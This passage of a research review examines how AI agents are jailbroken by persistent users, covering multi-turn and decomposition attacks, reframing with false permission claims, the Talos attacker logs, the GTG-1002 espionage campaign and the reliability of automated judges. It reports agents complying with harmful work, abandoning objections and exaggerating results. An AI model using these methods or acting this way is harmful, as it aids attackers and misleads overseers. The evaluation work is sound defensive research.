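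Percentage increases like this are easy to misread because they depend on the starting score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase was almost as large, at 101.9%, but it started so low that it finished at 32.3, well below Gemini 3 Flash's score on a single prompt. Gemini's increase was only 10.8%, and the margins of error on its two scores (about 6 points each) overlap, so its results are weak evidence that the long test found anything the short one missed. *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, EPFL's own account of the study, accurately reports that harmful task completion doubled for some models.

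Gemini 3 Flash was the most harmful of the five models on a single prompt, but Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook it under STING. The models' order on the discovery curves is similar whatever the number of plans. A buyer who chose Qwen3-Next over Gemini because it scored as less harmful on a single prompt would have chosen the model that gives in more to a persistent user.

X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack designed for chatbots. Talokar and colleagues gave its targets the same tools, but it scored lower than a single prompt on all five targets. An attack that is good at getting a model to write something forbidden may be poor at getting an agent to carry out a series of actions. Extra turns therefore don't guarantee a harder test, and a developer who tested an agent only with a chatbot attack could be falsely reassured.

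X-Teaming had five plans, so the fair comparison is with STING at five. The two also used different planners. Qwen3-Next played every role in X-Teaming, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote STING's plans. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because when the researchers replaced all of STING's models with weaker ones, including the planner, it still scored 55.7 against Qwen3-Next in English, about twice X-Teaming's 27.0.

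### Languages and reasoning effort

Talokar and colleagues ran three of the targets in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. Earlier studies of chatbots had found that models are easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data. To see whether this holds for agents, the researchers estimated hazard ratios, which compare the hazard in each language with the hazard in English:

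hazard for task i at plan s = (baseline for task i at plan s) × exp(β)

β is 0 for English, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio of the other language relative to English. A ratio of 1.5 means that a plan that hasn't yet succeeded is 50% more likely to succeed in that language than in English. Each task has its own baseline, so an easy task can't distort the comparison, but the model assumes that a language has the same effect on every task and plan.

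The effect of language varied by model, and the results don't show a general weakness in less common languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in Urdu (a ratio between 1.18 and 2.08), Ukrainian and French. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Telugu (0.44 to 0.74) and Hindi, mainly because it used its tools less well in those languages. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Five of the 18 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

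In the pooled results, GPT-5.1 gave in on 77% of prompts in at least one of the seven languages, compared with 44% in English. These figures combine seven separate runs that each used a single language, so they don't support the claim in EPFL's article that attacks became far more successful when attackers changed language between stages. Seven runs also gave STING seven times as many attempts with the same plans. The paper has no comparison with seven runs in English, so some or all of the increase could come from retries.

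These figures also show that the attempts are far from independent. The attacker's success rate against GPT-5.1 was between 44% and 53% in every language. If the seven runs had been independent, about 99% of the prompts would have succeeded at least once. Only 77% did, so the attacker failed on nearly a quarter of the prompts after trying up to 70 plans for each.

Reasoning before answering seems to help a little. With a budget of five plans in English, GPT-5.1 scored 34.1 with no reasoning, 30.3 at the medium setting and 31.5 at the high setting. Medium had the lowest score in all three languages tested, and the paper concludes that it is the safest setting. But its scores were at most 3 points below the high setting's, which is less than the margin of error on each score. The difference between some reasoning and none is larger, though still modest.

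In English, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons had a lower harm score than the version that doesn't (65.2 against 72.8), but slightly more prompts on which a plan succeeded (87.5% against 85.2%). The two measures can diverge because a target may satisfy a phase from what it already knows, without the tool actions that AgentHarm's grading checks for. This counts as a success on a discovery curve but adds little to the harm score.

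### What a count of plans leaves out

RMJD, like ANCHOR's turn counts, depends on both the attacker's skill and the agent's resistance. With a weaker attacker and weaker judges, STING's average score against Qwen3-Next across three languages stayed within 3 points of the original. When the researchers also replaced the strategist, the score fell from 69.7 to 58.8, although the agent was the same.

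Counting plans is also crude because a plan that succeeds in three messages counts the same as one that takes ten. ANCHOR's turn counts capture that difference, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) had earlier plotted survival curves by conversation round. But turns don't fully measure the effort of an attack either. For a person, inventing ten different plans may be the hardest part, while an automated attacker mostly uses computing time. Neither count includes the risk of getting caught. STING can always try a tenth plan, but a provider might have closed a real user's account after the third.

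The choice of budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose a third invented agent, C, gives in to the first plan on 40% of tasks and never gives in on the rest. With a budget of three plans, its RMJD is 1.2, which is worse than B's 0.9. With a budget of five, C has 2.0 and B has 2.4, so C looks safer. Each ranking is correct for an attacker who tries up to that many plans, so it's better to publish the whole curve.

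*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on chat models, first with the generous budgets of the original studies and then with at most ten interactions and no restarts. With the tighter limits, X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 percentage points, while that of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually, hardly changed. Against Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming went from 16 points ahead of Crescendo to 13 points behind.

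Extending a curve beyond the number of attempts tested is also unsafe. Earlier studies of jailbreaks that try many random variations of a prompt found that success follows a power law in the number of attempts, and that growth turns exponential when the number is very large. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both findings and attributes the exponential part to the limited size of the datasets. Researchers disagree about the curve even for this simple attack, so results from ten plans are a poor basis for predicting the results of a hundred.

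### Retries or decomposition

STING's attacker splits up the task, disguises its purpose and gets up to ten plans. The single-prompt test does none of this. A comparison that could separate decomposition from retries would need four results, and the paper provides harm scores for two of them:

| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | AgentHarm's single prompt | Not tested |
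| Task split into phases | No harm score reported | STING |

The best of ten tries will nearly always beat a single try, even if the tries are no better individually, as AgentHarm's small experiment with retries showed. That experiment relied on some randomness in the model's answers, but most of STING's targets ran at a setting that makes a model answer almost identically each time. Sending them the same prompt ten times would have achieved little, so the useful control would be ten different wordings of the whole task.

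Even the lower left cell wouldn't completely isolate the effect of decomposition, because the attacker can also retry within a plan. But one plan can't do better on average than the best of five, so the published scores imply that splitting and disguising the task in a single plan gained at most 1.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash. For Qwen3-Next the limit is 32.7 points, which is too high to tell whether decomposition or retrying explains the gain. Going from five plans to ten added only 4.9 points for Qwen3-Next.

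Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of decomposition. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses 253 harmful office and software tasks written to be split. An agent received each task either whole or in parts, six on average, with its history cleared between parts. It refused the parts much less often. This is good evidence for decomposition because splitting by itself lowers an attacker's odds, since every part must get through, whereas retrying a whole task requires only one success. If an agent refused each of six parts 10% of the time, independently, only 53% of tasks would get through. However, the study's decomposer also hid harmful details, so the result combines the effects of splitting and some disguise.

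*Magnet* (2026) keeps the parts of a task the same and changes only whether the user delivers them in one message, over several turns, or to a new agent each time. Among the attacks that failed, refusals were most common with one message and least common with new agents. Delivery therefore seems to matter even when the task's content doesn't change, though the effect varied a lot between models.

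Evidence from chat models is mixed on how much retries matter. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one attempt each and found that multi-turn conversations still succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts, so retries can't fully explain the multi-turn advantage. But Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one fixed strategy, with some randomness, eventually did about as well as a list of different strategies. In ANCHOR, by contrast, the auditor completed only 2 of 10 tasks without its set of strategies. The results may differ because Zhang's fixed strategy still adapted each message to the conversation, which may have supplied the variety that ANCHOR's reduced auditor lacked.

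Multi-turn conversations may not help all attacks equally. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether agents would make unauthorised payments. Over six categories of attack at its middle levels of difficulty, single messages produced 10 such payments and multi-turn conversations produced 130, from a similar number of attempts. But 112 of the 130 came from one category, which relied on forged receipts. Without that category, the totals were 9 and 18, out of more than 30,000 attempts of each kind. An average such as STING's could hide a similar concentration, so a developer trying to fix the weakness would need separate results for each method.

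## Evidence from production coding tools and recorded misuse

STING gave its agents simulated tools, so its results may not carry over to the products programmers use. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple tested one of those products, GitHub Copilot, in Visual Studio Code, using the default settings and the normal interface.

Their 204 harmful prompts came from three public collections. Hammurabi's Code, which supplied 78, covers harmful programming tasks, while HarmBench (75) and AdvBench (51) cover harmful requests more broadly. Two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) each received every prompt in four ways, which makes 816 attempts per row:

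| How the prompt reached the model | Harmful completions |
|---|---|
| Typed into the chat | 8 of 816 |
| Read from a data file | 8 of 816 |
| Part of a single request to edit code | 8 of 816 |
| Spread over an ordinary development session | 816 of 816 |

In the development sessions, the harmful content appeared in files that the agent wrote rather than in its chat replies. Neither moving a request into a file nor turning it into one programming job is enough to explain why the agent wrote this content, because each model complied with the same number of prompts in all three direct conditions (see the second and third rows).

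All 24 harmful completions in the direct conditions, 8 per condition, were on prompts from Hammurabi's Code. The models refused every direct request from HarmBench (2024) and AdvBench (2023), but developers have had plenty of time to train on those prompts or similar ones. With new prompts, the direct conditions might have produced more harmful answers, and the gap might have been smaller.

The development session followed a fixed script, including the user's comments on the agent's work, so the user didn't adapt to refusals. Adapting was unnecessary because no session ended in a refusal. The first harmful content appeared after about six exchanges. Haiku held out for an average of 19.7 turns in ANCHOR, but that figure covers an entire crime, while the six exchanges cover only the lead-up to the first harmful answers and exclude the work of devising the script.

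Two experts read all 816 answers from the development sessions without knowing which model had written them. An answer counted as harmful only if it was specific, usable and did what the prompt asked, so partial answers and general warnings counted as failures. Both experts judged every answer harmful. Because they saw no failures, their agreement doesn't show how well they would have recognised one. A mix of harmful answers and failures would have tested them better. They also didn't review the answers from the direct conditions.

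The 816 successes also aren't independent. Kumar and Maple added the prompts in small batches within a session, and a model that has accepted one batch may be more likely to accept the next. If each model's 204 answers came from one session, the study amounts to four successful sessions, which would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate per session as low as 47%. The contrast with the direct conditions would still be striking, but 100% would be a poor estimate of how often the script works.

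The results cover one product and models from two companies. GitHub, Anthropic and Google can change the models, hidden instructions and filters at any time, so repeating the test might give different results. The researchers reported the problem to the affected companies and withheld the exact prompts, which protects the public but makes the study harder to check.

### AdvCLI and A3S-Bench

AdvCLI is a benchmark of 140 tasks for command-line agents. Forty are direct requests, which a tester can compare with the other tasks. But unless the two groups call for the same work, a difference in refusal rates could come from the tasks themselves. The Copilot study avoids this problem by using the same prompts throughout.

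A3S-Bench is much larger. Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, describe how they generated its 2,254 multi-turn test cases automatically and ran them on OpenClaw agents with eleven different models. Each case starts as an ordinary job, such as managing files or analysing data, and a program then adds something harmful. A judge model reads the full trajectory and decides whether the agent carried out the harmful action, refused, evaded the issue or asked for clarification. Its decisions on whether the harm occurred closely matched those of human reviewers, with an F1 score of 93.2%. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were right with the share of real cases it found.)

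Attacks that earlier researchers had developed for chatbots succeeded in 22.9% of cases on average. Attacks that Ma and colleagues designed for agents, some of which spread the harmful objective over several turns, succeeded in 47.4%. This supports the finding from X-Teaming that testing an agent with attacks built for chatbots can make it look safer than it is.

However, the 47.4% covers both attacks in the user's messages and prompt injection, where the user is innocent and the attack is in a file or web page, so it isn't a rate of compliance with malicious users. The user's messages are also written in advance, so the test doesn't include a user who reacts to a refusal.

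### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

All of these tests use invented users. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of real users. Coding agents log what their users type, and Talos had collected logs that attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

The tricks Talos found were unsophisticated. Often the user claimed to own the target or to have permission to attack it, and the model went ahead without checking. Other users described the work as a hacking competition or as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. These are forms of reframing. Some attackers also split risky work across several sessions and files, as in decomposition, and some saved a general claim of permission in the agent's memory so they wouldn't have to repeat it.

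The models did object in some cases, with varying results:

| What the user was doing | Stated purpose | Model's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Testing defences at home | Complied, then objected repeatedly | Basic tool already complete |
| Running a bulk-mail system | Contacting former users | Objected, then withdrew the objection | System ran, with serious faults |
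| Attacking apps on Telegram | Openly malicious | Objected | User switched to a model without safeguards and succeeded |
| Testing the security of Brazilian websites | Authorised testing | Refused some attacks and ran others | About 1.9 million passwords tried, none of which worked |
| Accessing private camera feeds | A hacking competition | Carried out the work | Recordings found, but an attempt to take over the server failed |

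In the first case, the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted to direct their traffic at targets. The model objected as the purpose became clearer, and kept objecting while the user insisted the devices were simulated. In ANCHOR, this session would probably count as compliance, because the agent had already supplied the basic tool. Yet the objections made it hard for someone with little programming knowledge to repair and extend the tool.

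The model warned the user sending bulk mail that the messages would deceive people who had never signed up for the service. When the user replied that the addresses belonged to former users, the model dropped its objection. It even suggested a harmless explanation for the mailing lists' names, although the files described the lists as audiences from unrelated companies. Like the agents in AgentHazard, the model continued the work despite the evidence in the folder.

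A model's refusal can also fail to prevent harm because the attacker can switch to another model. The Telegram attacker spent a long time trying to persuade the first model, then moved to one without safeguards. That agent was good enough to find real flaws and copy a database with more than 1,300 users. An audit of the first model alone would correctly record a refusal, but that refusal makes the public safer only if the replacement is worse at the job.

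The most organised use of decomposition was a toolkit called Hephaestus, which could break into systems without a person directing each step. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the whole objective, and used neutral wording. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no evidence that any model objected. The attackers didn't need to be persistent, because the toolkit split the tasks before a model could refuse them. As in ANCHOR, they combined splitting with rewording, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

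A model cannot easily judge from a description alone whether a user has permission to test a system. One user in the logs was apparently a legitimate researcher, whose files listed the systems a company had allowed outsiders to test. The agent helped produce more than 40 findings. The models often demanded proof of permission from other users, but sometimes continued after a user simply repeated that the work was for a bug bounty. In the Brazilian case, Talos found evidence both for and against the work being genuine consultancy.

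### Skill and the difference between compliance and harm

Talos concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices could build malicious tools that technically worked, but often couldn't improve or repair them. Skilled attackers built far more effective systems. The user's skill therefore still affects the outcome after the agent agrees to help.

The bulk mailer, for example, understood email well but apparently had limited programming skills. The agent built the sending system, the database and the dashboards, but the messages failed an authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting them. Much of the work was fixing faults the agent had introduced. ANCHOR's emulated email program might not have exposed these faults.

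However, a failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe. The agent that tried 1.9 million passwords and found none that worked could do much more harm with better information or a weaker target.

The presence of AI on an attacker's machine doesn't prove that it contributed to an attack. Talos describes a network of hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once. The attacker used an AI assistant to manage servers, but the recovered conversations don't connect the assistant to the mining software. In another case, the researchers found password-stealing tools and the user's standing instructions for an agent, but no conversation. They could infer that AI had helped, but they couldn't tell whether the model had ever refused.

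### The GTG-1002 campaign

An AI company can study misuse by examining conversations with its own models. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a campaign it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

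The attackers used the same two approaches that later appeared in Talos's logs. They reframed the work by claiming to be from legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests, and they decomposed it into separate technical tasks that looked routine without the wider plan. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a system to attacking it.

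This is stronger evidence that agents are useful to skilled attackers than that they are useful to beginners, because the group had built its own system to coordinate the work and its people still had to check the results. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Such errors make an agent less useful to criminals, but developers can't rely on them as a safeguard, since the next model may make fewer.

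Most of the details come from Anthropic alone. Only the company had access to the sessions, but it also had a commercial interest in how people saw its product and its response. Its estimate of 80–90% is therefore weaker evidence than a figure independent researchers could check. The basic pattern is easier to accept, because Talos found the same methods on other attackers' machines.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

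The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, had its own staff play malicious users. In spring 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released that November, describes two tests about a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two about an attack on the electrical grid, with each chatbot tested on one scenario.

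All four chatbots applied some safeguard, such as refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around these safeguards and obtained information for an attack from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then used their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post about the full report, adds that GAO's prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms and that the investigators succeeded only after they began adapting their messages to the replies. If this second-hand account is accurate, all four chatbots would have passed a test limited to the prewritten prompts.

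Brinsa also writes that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. OpenAI and GAO may have disagreed about some responses, but both could also be right, because a conversation can add up to a usable plan even if almost every answer is acceptable by itself. Glukhov and colleagues described this problem in 2023.

After the tests, OpenAI sent the requests behind those 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Even if it's correct, the replay is a weak test of persistence, because the investigators wrote their messages in response to an older model and would presumably have written different ones if Astra had refused them.

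MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that GAO's investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI therefore asked which details had come from ChatGPT. Anthropic questioned whether AI gave the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search, which GAO didn't measure. Some answers contained errors, including inaccurate maps. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots would improve a real attacker's chances.

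GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't rank the platforms from its results. The tests also used chatbots rather than command-line agents, so the investigators had to assemble the plans themselves. A command-line agent could do more of that work, but GAO's results don't show whether it would comply with such a request.

One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history, and GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors. A late suspension can't take back information the user already has, but it might still interrupt a longer project.

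### The attempts that nobody records

A single genuine log can show that a coding agent will sometimes accept a false claim of permission and continue, but researchers can't estimate how often this happens without also knowing how many attempts failed. Talos reports many successes and several objections but no refusal rate, and its collection isn't a random sample of malicious users.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an agent. A refusal makes 900 give up, and the other 100 succeed. The successful users may run their tools for months, so researchers might find logs from 20% of them but from only 1% of those who gave up. They would have 20 logs from successful users and 9 from unsuccessful ones. About 69% of the logs would end in success, although only 10% of the users succeeded.

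The collection could also understate how often malicious users succeed. Talos depended on attackers making mistakes, and skilled attackers may be better both at hiding or deleting their logs and at getting help from an agent. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so correcting for them would be guesswork.

AI companies could estimate more reliably how often malicious users succeed after a refusal, because their records include people who gave up after one message as well as those who kept going. A company could take a random sample of accounts, identify the malicious users and count how many succeeded after being refused. But the count would depend on identifying those users correctly, which Talos couldn't always do even with long logs of the users' work.

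## How far the scores can be trusted

The attackers' logs that Cisco Talos collected show that an agent can agree to help and still produce something that doesn't work. A refusal rate can't show this, so Song and Qi combine it with two grades in what they call the Harm & Risk Score:

Harm & Risk Score = (1 − r) × (h + c) / 2

Here r is the refusal rate, h is the average help the agent gave toward the crime, and c is the average scale of harm its artifacts could cause. Both h and c range from 0 to 100 and are averaged only over the runs the agent didn't refuse. If an agent refused 60% of tasks and the mean of h and c was 55 on the rest, its score would be 0.4 × 55 = 22. This is the same as averaging over all tasks and counting each refusal as zero.

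The formula comes from StrongREJECT, a 2024 chatbot test that grades each answer for how specific and convincing it is. Help and scale are less alike than those two qualities, so averaging them can hide large differences between cases. For example, full help with a petty theft (h = 100, c = 10) and slight help with a catastrophe (h = 20, c = 90) both score 55.

### Two versions of one score

Some of the published scores don't follow the formula. Under direct requests, the three large open models refused 55–72% of tasks, and the paper gives them scores of 51–58. But at a refusal rate of 55%, the formula can't produce more than 45, even if h and c are both 100. According to the caption of the paper's chart, these scores are (h + c) / 2 for the runs that weren't refused. Including the refusal factor would lower them to between 14 and 26.

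The scores in the comparison with Petri, all for Claude Haiku 4.5, look as if they do include the factor. The last two columns below are calculated from the published ones:

| Auditing tool | Refusal rate | Published score | Most the formula allows | Implied score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 78.6% | 13.0 | 21.4 | 61 |
| Petri with ANCHOR's tasks | 96.6% | 1.5 | 3.4 | 44 |
| The same, with role-play instructions | 85.7% | 5.7 | 14.3 | 40 |
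| The same, with a stronger auditor | 82.6% | 12.9 | 17.4 | 74 |
| ANCHOR | 0% | 82.1 | 100 | 82 |

All four Petri scores are below the formula's limit. If the scores left out refusals, Haiku would have averaged 1.5 out of 100 on the tasks it accepted in the second row, and work that useless would hardly count as compliance. The paper doesn't state which version it used here, but the formula fits these scores much better.

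The published scores of 82.1 and 13.0 make Haiku's work look six times as harmful with ANCHOR, but most of that gap comes from refusals. When Haiku did help, it scored about 61 with Petri, 74 with Petri and the stronger auditor, and 82 with ANCHOR. The 61 and 74 are themselves uncertain because, judging by the refusal rates, they come from about six and four sessions respectively.

A reader also can't compare Petri's scores with the ones for direct requests, because a model that refused most requests but did bad things in the rest would look much worse on one set of scores than on the other.

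Leaving out refusals also hides some of the effect of pressure. The second auditor model got past many more refusals than the first, but scores were slightly lower with it, ranging from 44 to 64 instead of 48 to 68. The average also covers different tasks at each level of pressure. An agent that refuses most requests probably accepts the milder ones, so the worst crimes enter its average only when pressure makes it accept those too.

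The full auditor agent brought refusals to zero, which made the two versions identical. Its scores of 65.3 to 82.8 are therefore the easiest to interpret, at least with respect to the formula.

### What a score of 50 means in money

The judge's instructions define a c of 0 as a loss of at most a few thousand dollars or harm to a few people, and a c of 100 as a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or thousands of deaths. These endpoints don't fit the paper's main text, which associates scores of 40–55 with losses of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The judge also had a seven-level rubric, so the endpoints weren't its only guide.

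If "a few thousand" means $3,000 and "hundreds of millions" means $300 million, a score of 50 means about $150 million when each point adds the same amount of money, or about $1 million when each point multiplies the loss by the same factor. Going by the main text, it could mean more than $1 billion. The scores may still rank sessions by scale if the judge was consistent, but they can't be reliably converted into dollars.

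One of the paper's most alarming results is that, with the auditor agent, 78–83% of the sessions with Haiku, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash scored above 70. Song and Qi interpret scores above 70 as a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar harm, but on the scale in the judge's instructions, even a score of 100 doesn't require a billion dollars of harm.

The rubric is based on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The policy gives hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe, about a thousand times the loss at the top of the judge's scale. A California law, SB 53, sets its threshold at more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a single incident. A session that deserved a score of 100 for potential deaths would meet both standards, but one that deserved it for financial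 loss might meet neither.

### Whether the artifacts work

Because the judge assumes that someone is using and maintaining the artifacts, c measures how much harm they would do if everything worked, not how likely they are to work. A program that could steal $100 million but works once in a thousand attempts would score higher than one that could steal $1 million and works half the time, even though the second has the higher expected loss ($500,000 compared with $100,000).

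Song and Qi report no test of whether the artifacts work. An agent could run its own scripts in the project folder, but could try them only on emulated applications. For the two catastrophic scenarios, the paper's appendix contains the auditor's completed to-do lists rather than the agent's files, and according to the paper, nobody implemented the systems. A ticked item shows that a language model accepted what the agent did. It isn't evidence that a specialist would find the work usable, and in biology a plausible document can be very far from a working method.

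Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm that would not have occurred without the model, but ANCHOR's judge isn't asked whether the agent made a difference. The tasks come from crimes that people have already committed, apparently without an AI agent. An agent might still let a criminal work faster or on a larger scale, or let someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. To test this, researchers could give some participants an agent and others only ordinary software and a search engine, then have experts grade the results without knowing who used the agent. The tasks could be harmless stand-ins for the crimes, such as reconciling the accounts of an imaginary company.

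### One judge for every session

Song and Qi used three judges to approve the rewritten tasks but only one, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to score the sessions. They don't report how often its scores matched human ones. One of the models it scored, Gemini-3-Flash, is from its own family, and judge models sometimes score similar models too highly.

The researchers overturned GPT-5.2's two refusals by hand, but they don't describe a similar review of the sessions that the judge counted as compliance. Reviewing only the refusals can raise the compliance rate but not lower it.

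The same mistake may have affected the direct requests. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of those, or about 186 of 300. If some of these refusals also came with finished harmful artifacts, GPT-5.2 was more compliant from the start than it seems, and persistence changed less. The effect may be small, since a plain refusal of a single message is easier to recognise than one at the end of a long session.

Other studies suggest that judges more often make the opposite mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they significantly overestimate how often attacks succeed. One reason is that attacks can make a model produce distorted text, which differs from the ordinary harmful answers that judges learn to recognise. An attack may then appear to improve because it is better at confusing the judge.

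The results for agents can be better than this. In *SynChain* (2026), people reviewed 100 recorded agent runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 96. In all four disagreements, the judge had reported a successful attack and the people hadn't. Four cases are too few to prove a bias, because if both kinds of error were equally likely, all four would still be the same kind one time in eight. A judge this accurate can easily distinguish 20% compliance from 80%, but not 97% from 100%, so ANCHOR's claim of complete compliance needs more human checking than a claim of very high compliance would.

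### When three judges read the same runs

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They hid harmful commands in skill files, which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. The user in these tests was innocent, so the results don't show how agents respond to a malicious one, but the judges faced a similar problem. Three small language models read 5,629 runs and decided whether the agent had said that it would run the hidden command or confirmed that it had. These are the shares of runs that each judge marked as successful attacks:

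| Judge | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Majority of the three | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | −0.06 |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Gemini CLI, the published figures imply that any two judges agreed on about 94% of runs. Judges who say yes to nearly everything would agree on about 88% by chance, so kappa is about (0.94 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or 0.5, which researchers usually call moderate. For Qwen Code, the judges agreed on about 51% of runs and would be expected to agree on 53% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero.

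Gemini CLI usually announced that it would run the command, whereas Qwen Code often mentioned the command and then continued its assigned job. Llama-3-8B tended to count Qwen Code's response as a success and Mistral-7B tended not to, so their disagreement wasn't random. A study with only one of these judges could have reported almost any result for Qwen Code, depending on the judge. Many ANCHOR sessions may be similarly ambiguous, since agents can object and help in the same session.

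The majority vote worked much better. One of the researchers labelled 220 of the runs on which the judges split, without seeing their votes. The majority vote agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.85 for Qwen Code and 0.83 for Gemini CLI. The evidence would be stronger with a second human labeller, especially since the first helped design the study.

A more capable judge didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to settle the split votes, its kappa with the human labels for Qwen Code was only 0.59. The model tended to judge by whether the command had run, while the study's definition also counted an agent that said it would run the command. Defining success precisely may help more than using a better model.

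Judges can also invent evidence. In early runs, one judge made up the supporting quotations for most of the successes it claimed, so the researchers had a program discard any quotation that wasn't in the transcript. ANCHOR's judge of individual activities may cite a quotation or a paraphrase, and a program can't easily check a paraphrase.

### Checking what changed

In their skill-file study, Yang and colleagues could confirm that the harmful command had executed in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the test's two-minute limit and restricted environment rather than to caution by the agents. Still, their 95.5% figure for Gemini CLI reflects what the agent said it would do.

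Some tests avoid this problem by inspecting the results. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) used a language model to judge most tasks, but for 50 tasks with malicious pop-up windows it instead checked where the agent clicked, which showed whether the attack had worked.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. For each of 3,876 harmful tasks, they wrote a program to check the result after a run, for example by looking for an unauthorised payment in the imitation PayPal. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's developer kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A judge who relied on the closing message could miss the payment and record this as good behaviour.

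In DTap's tests with a malicious user, the highest attack success rate was 59.6%, for OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is well below ANCHOR's 100%, but the difference may be due to the attacks rather than stricter grading. Chen and colleagues prepared theirs against a different agent, whereas ANCHOR's auditor adapts to the agent it is testing.

A mechanical check can also be wrong. If a test counts a missing file as proof that the agent deleted it, the attack will "succeed" whenever the file was missing from the start. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects any case whose success condition is already true before the agent acts. It also keeps only cases in which the attack worked on a trial agent. This proves that each attack is possible, but makes the success rates a poor estimate of how often attacks in general would work. The attacks are hidden in material that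 the agent reads, so the user is again innocent.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what should count as a successful attack. Each of its 46 scenarios has a rule the agent must follow, a specific violation for the attacker to cause, and a program that checks for evidence of that violation. Neither the agent's words nor the attacker's report can determine whether an attack succeeded. The program also records delivery failures and timeouts separately, because an attack that never reached the agent cannot show whether the agent would have resisted it.

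In one of two published trial runs, an automated attacker sent ten messages to a coding agent to obtain a secret key. The agent ran some diagnostic checks that gave the attacker material for its next requests, but it never revealed the key. In the other, an office agent first refused to pass on three confidential figures, then accepted an unverified claim of permission and disclosed them all by the fifth message. GreyZone gives the coding agent no points for its help because it didn't reveal the key, though ANCHOR's judge might have given it some.

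This approach would suit some of ANCHOR's tasks better than others. A program could check whether money had left an account, but ANCHOR's bank would be a language model that invents its replies, so there might be no reliable balance to inspect. Larger projects have no single end state, and whether a set of accounts is fraudulent depends on facts outside the file. The outcome can also look fine when the agent behaved badly along the way. For example, an agent that searched through private files and then sent nothing might leave no trace in the final state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that GPT-5's success rate on ordinary retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when the test also checked how the agent had done the work. It is sensible to have programs check the facts they can and judges read the rest.

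### How real the surroundings were

Every test discussed so far simplifies the real world in some way. Zhou and colleagues run ten independently developed applications, but even they simulate some outside services, such as a stock-trading system.

Song and Qi tested whether more realistic surroundings change the results by having the auditor prepare a workplace for Haiku before each session. To keep clues about the crime out of the documents, the auditor first reduced the scenario to ordinary working conditions, such as the user's job and industry. An unmodified model then wrote the documents from that summary. Haiku refused none of the 30 tasks with or without the workplace, but the grades changed:

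| Average grade | Ordinary session | With a prepared workplace |
|---|---|---|
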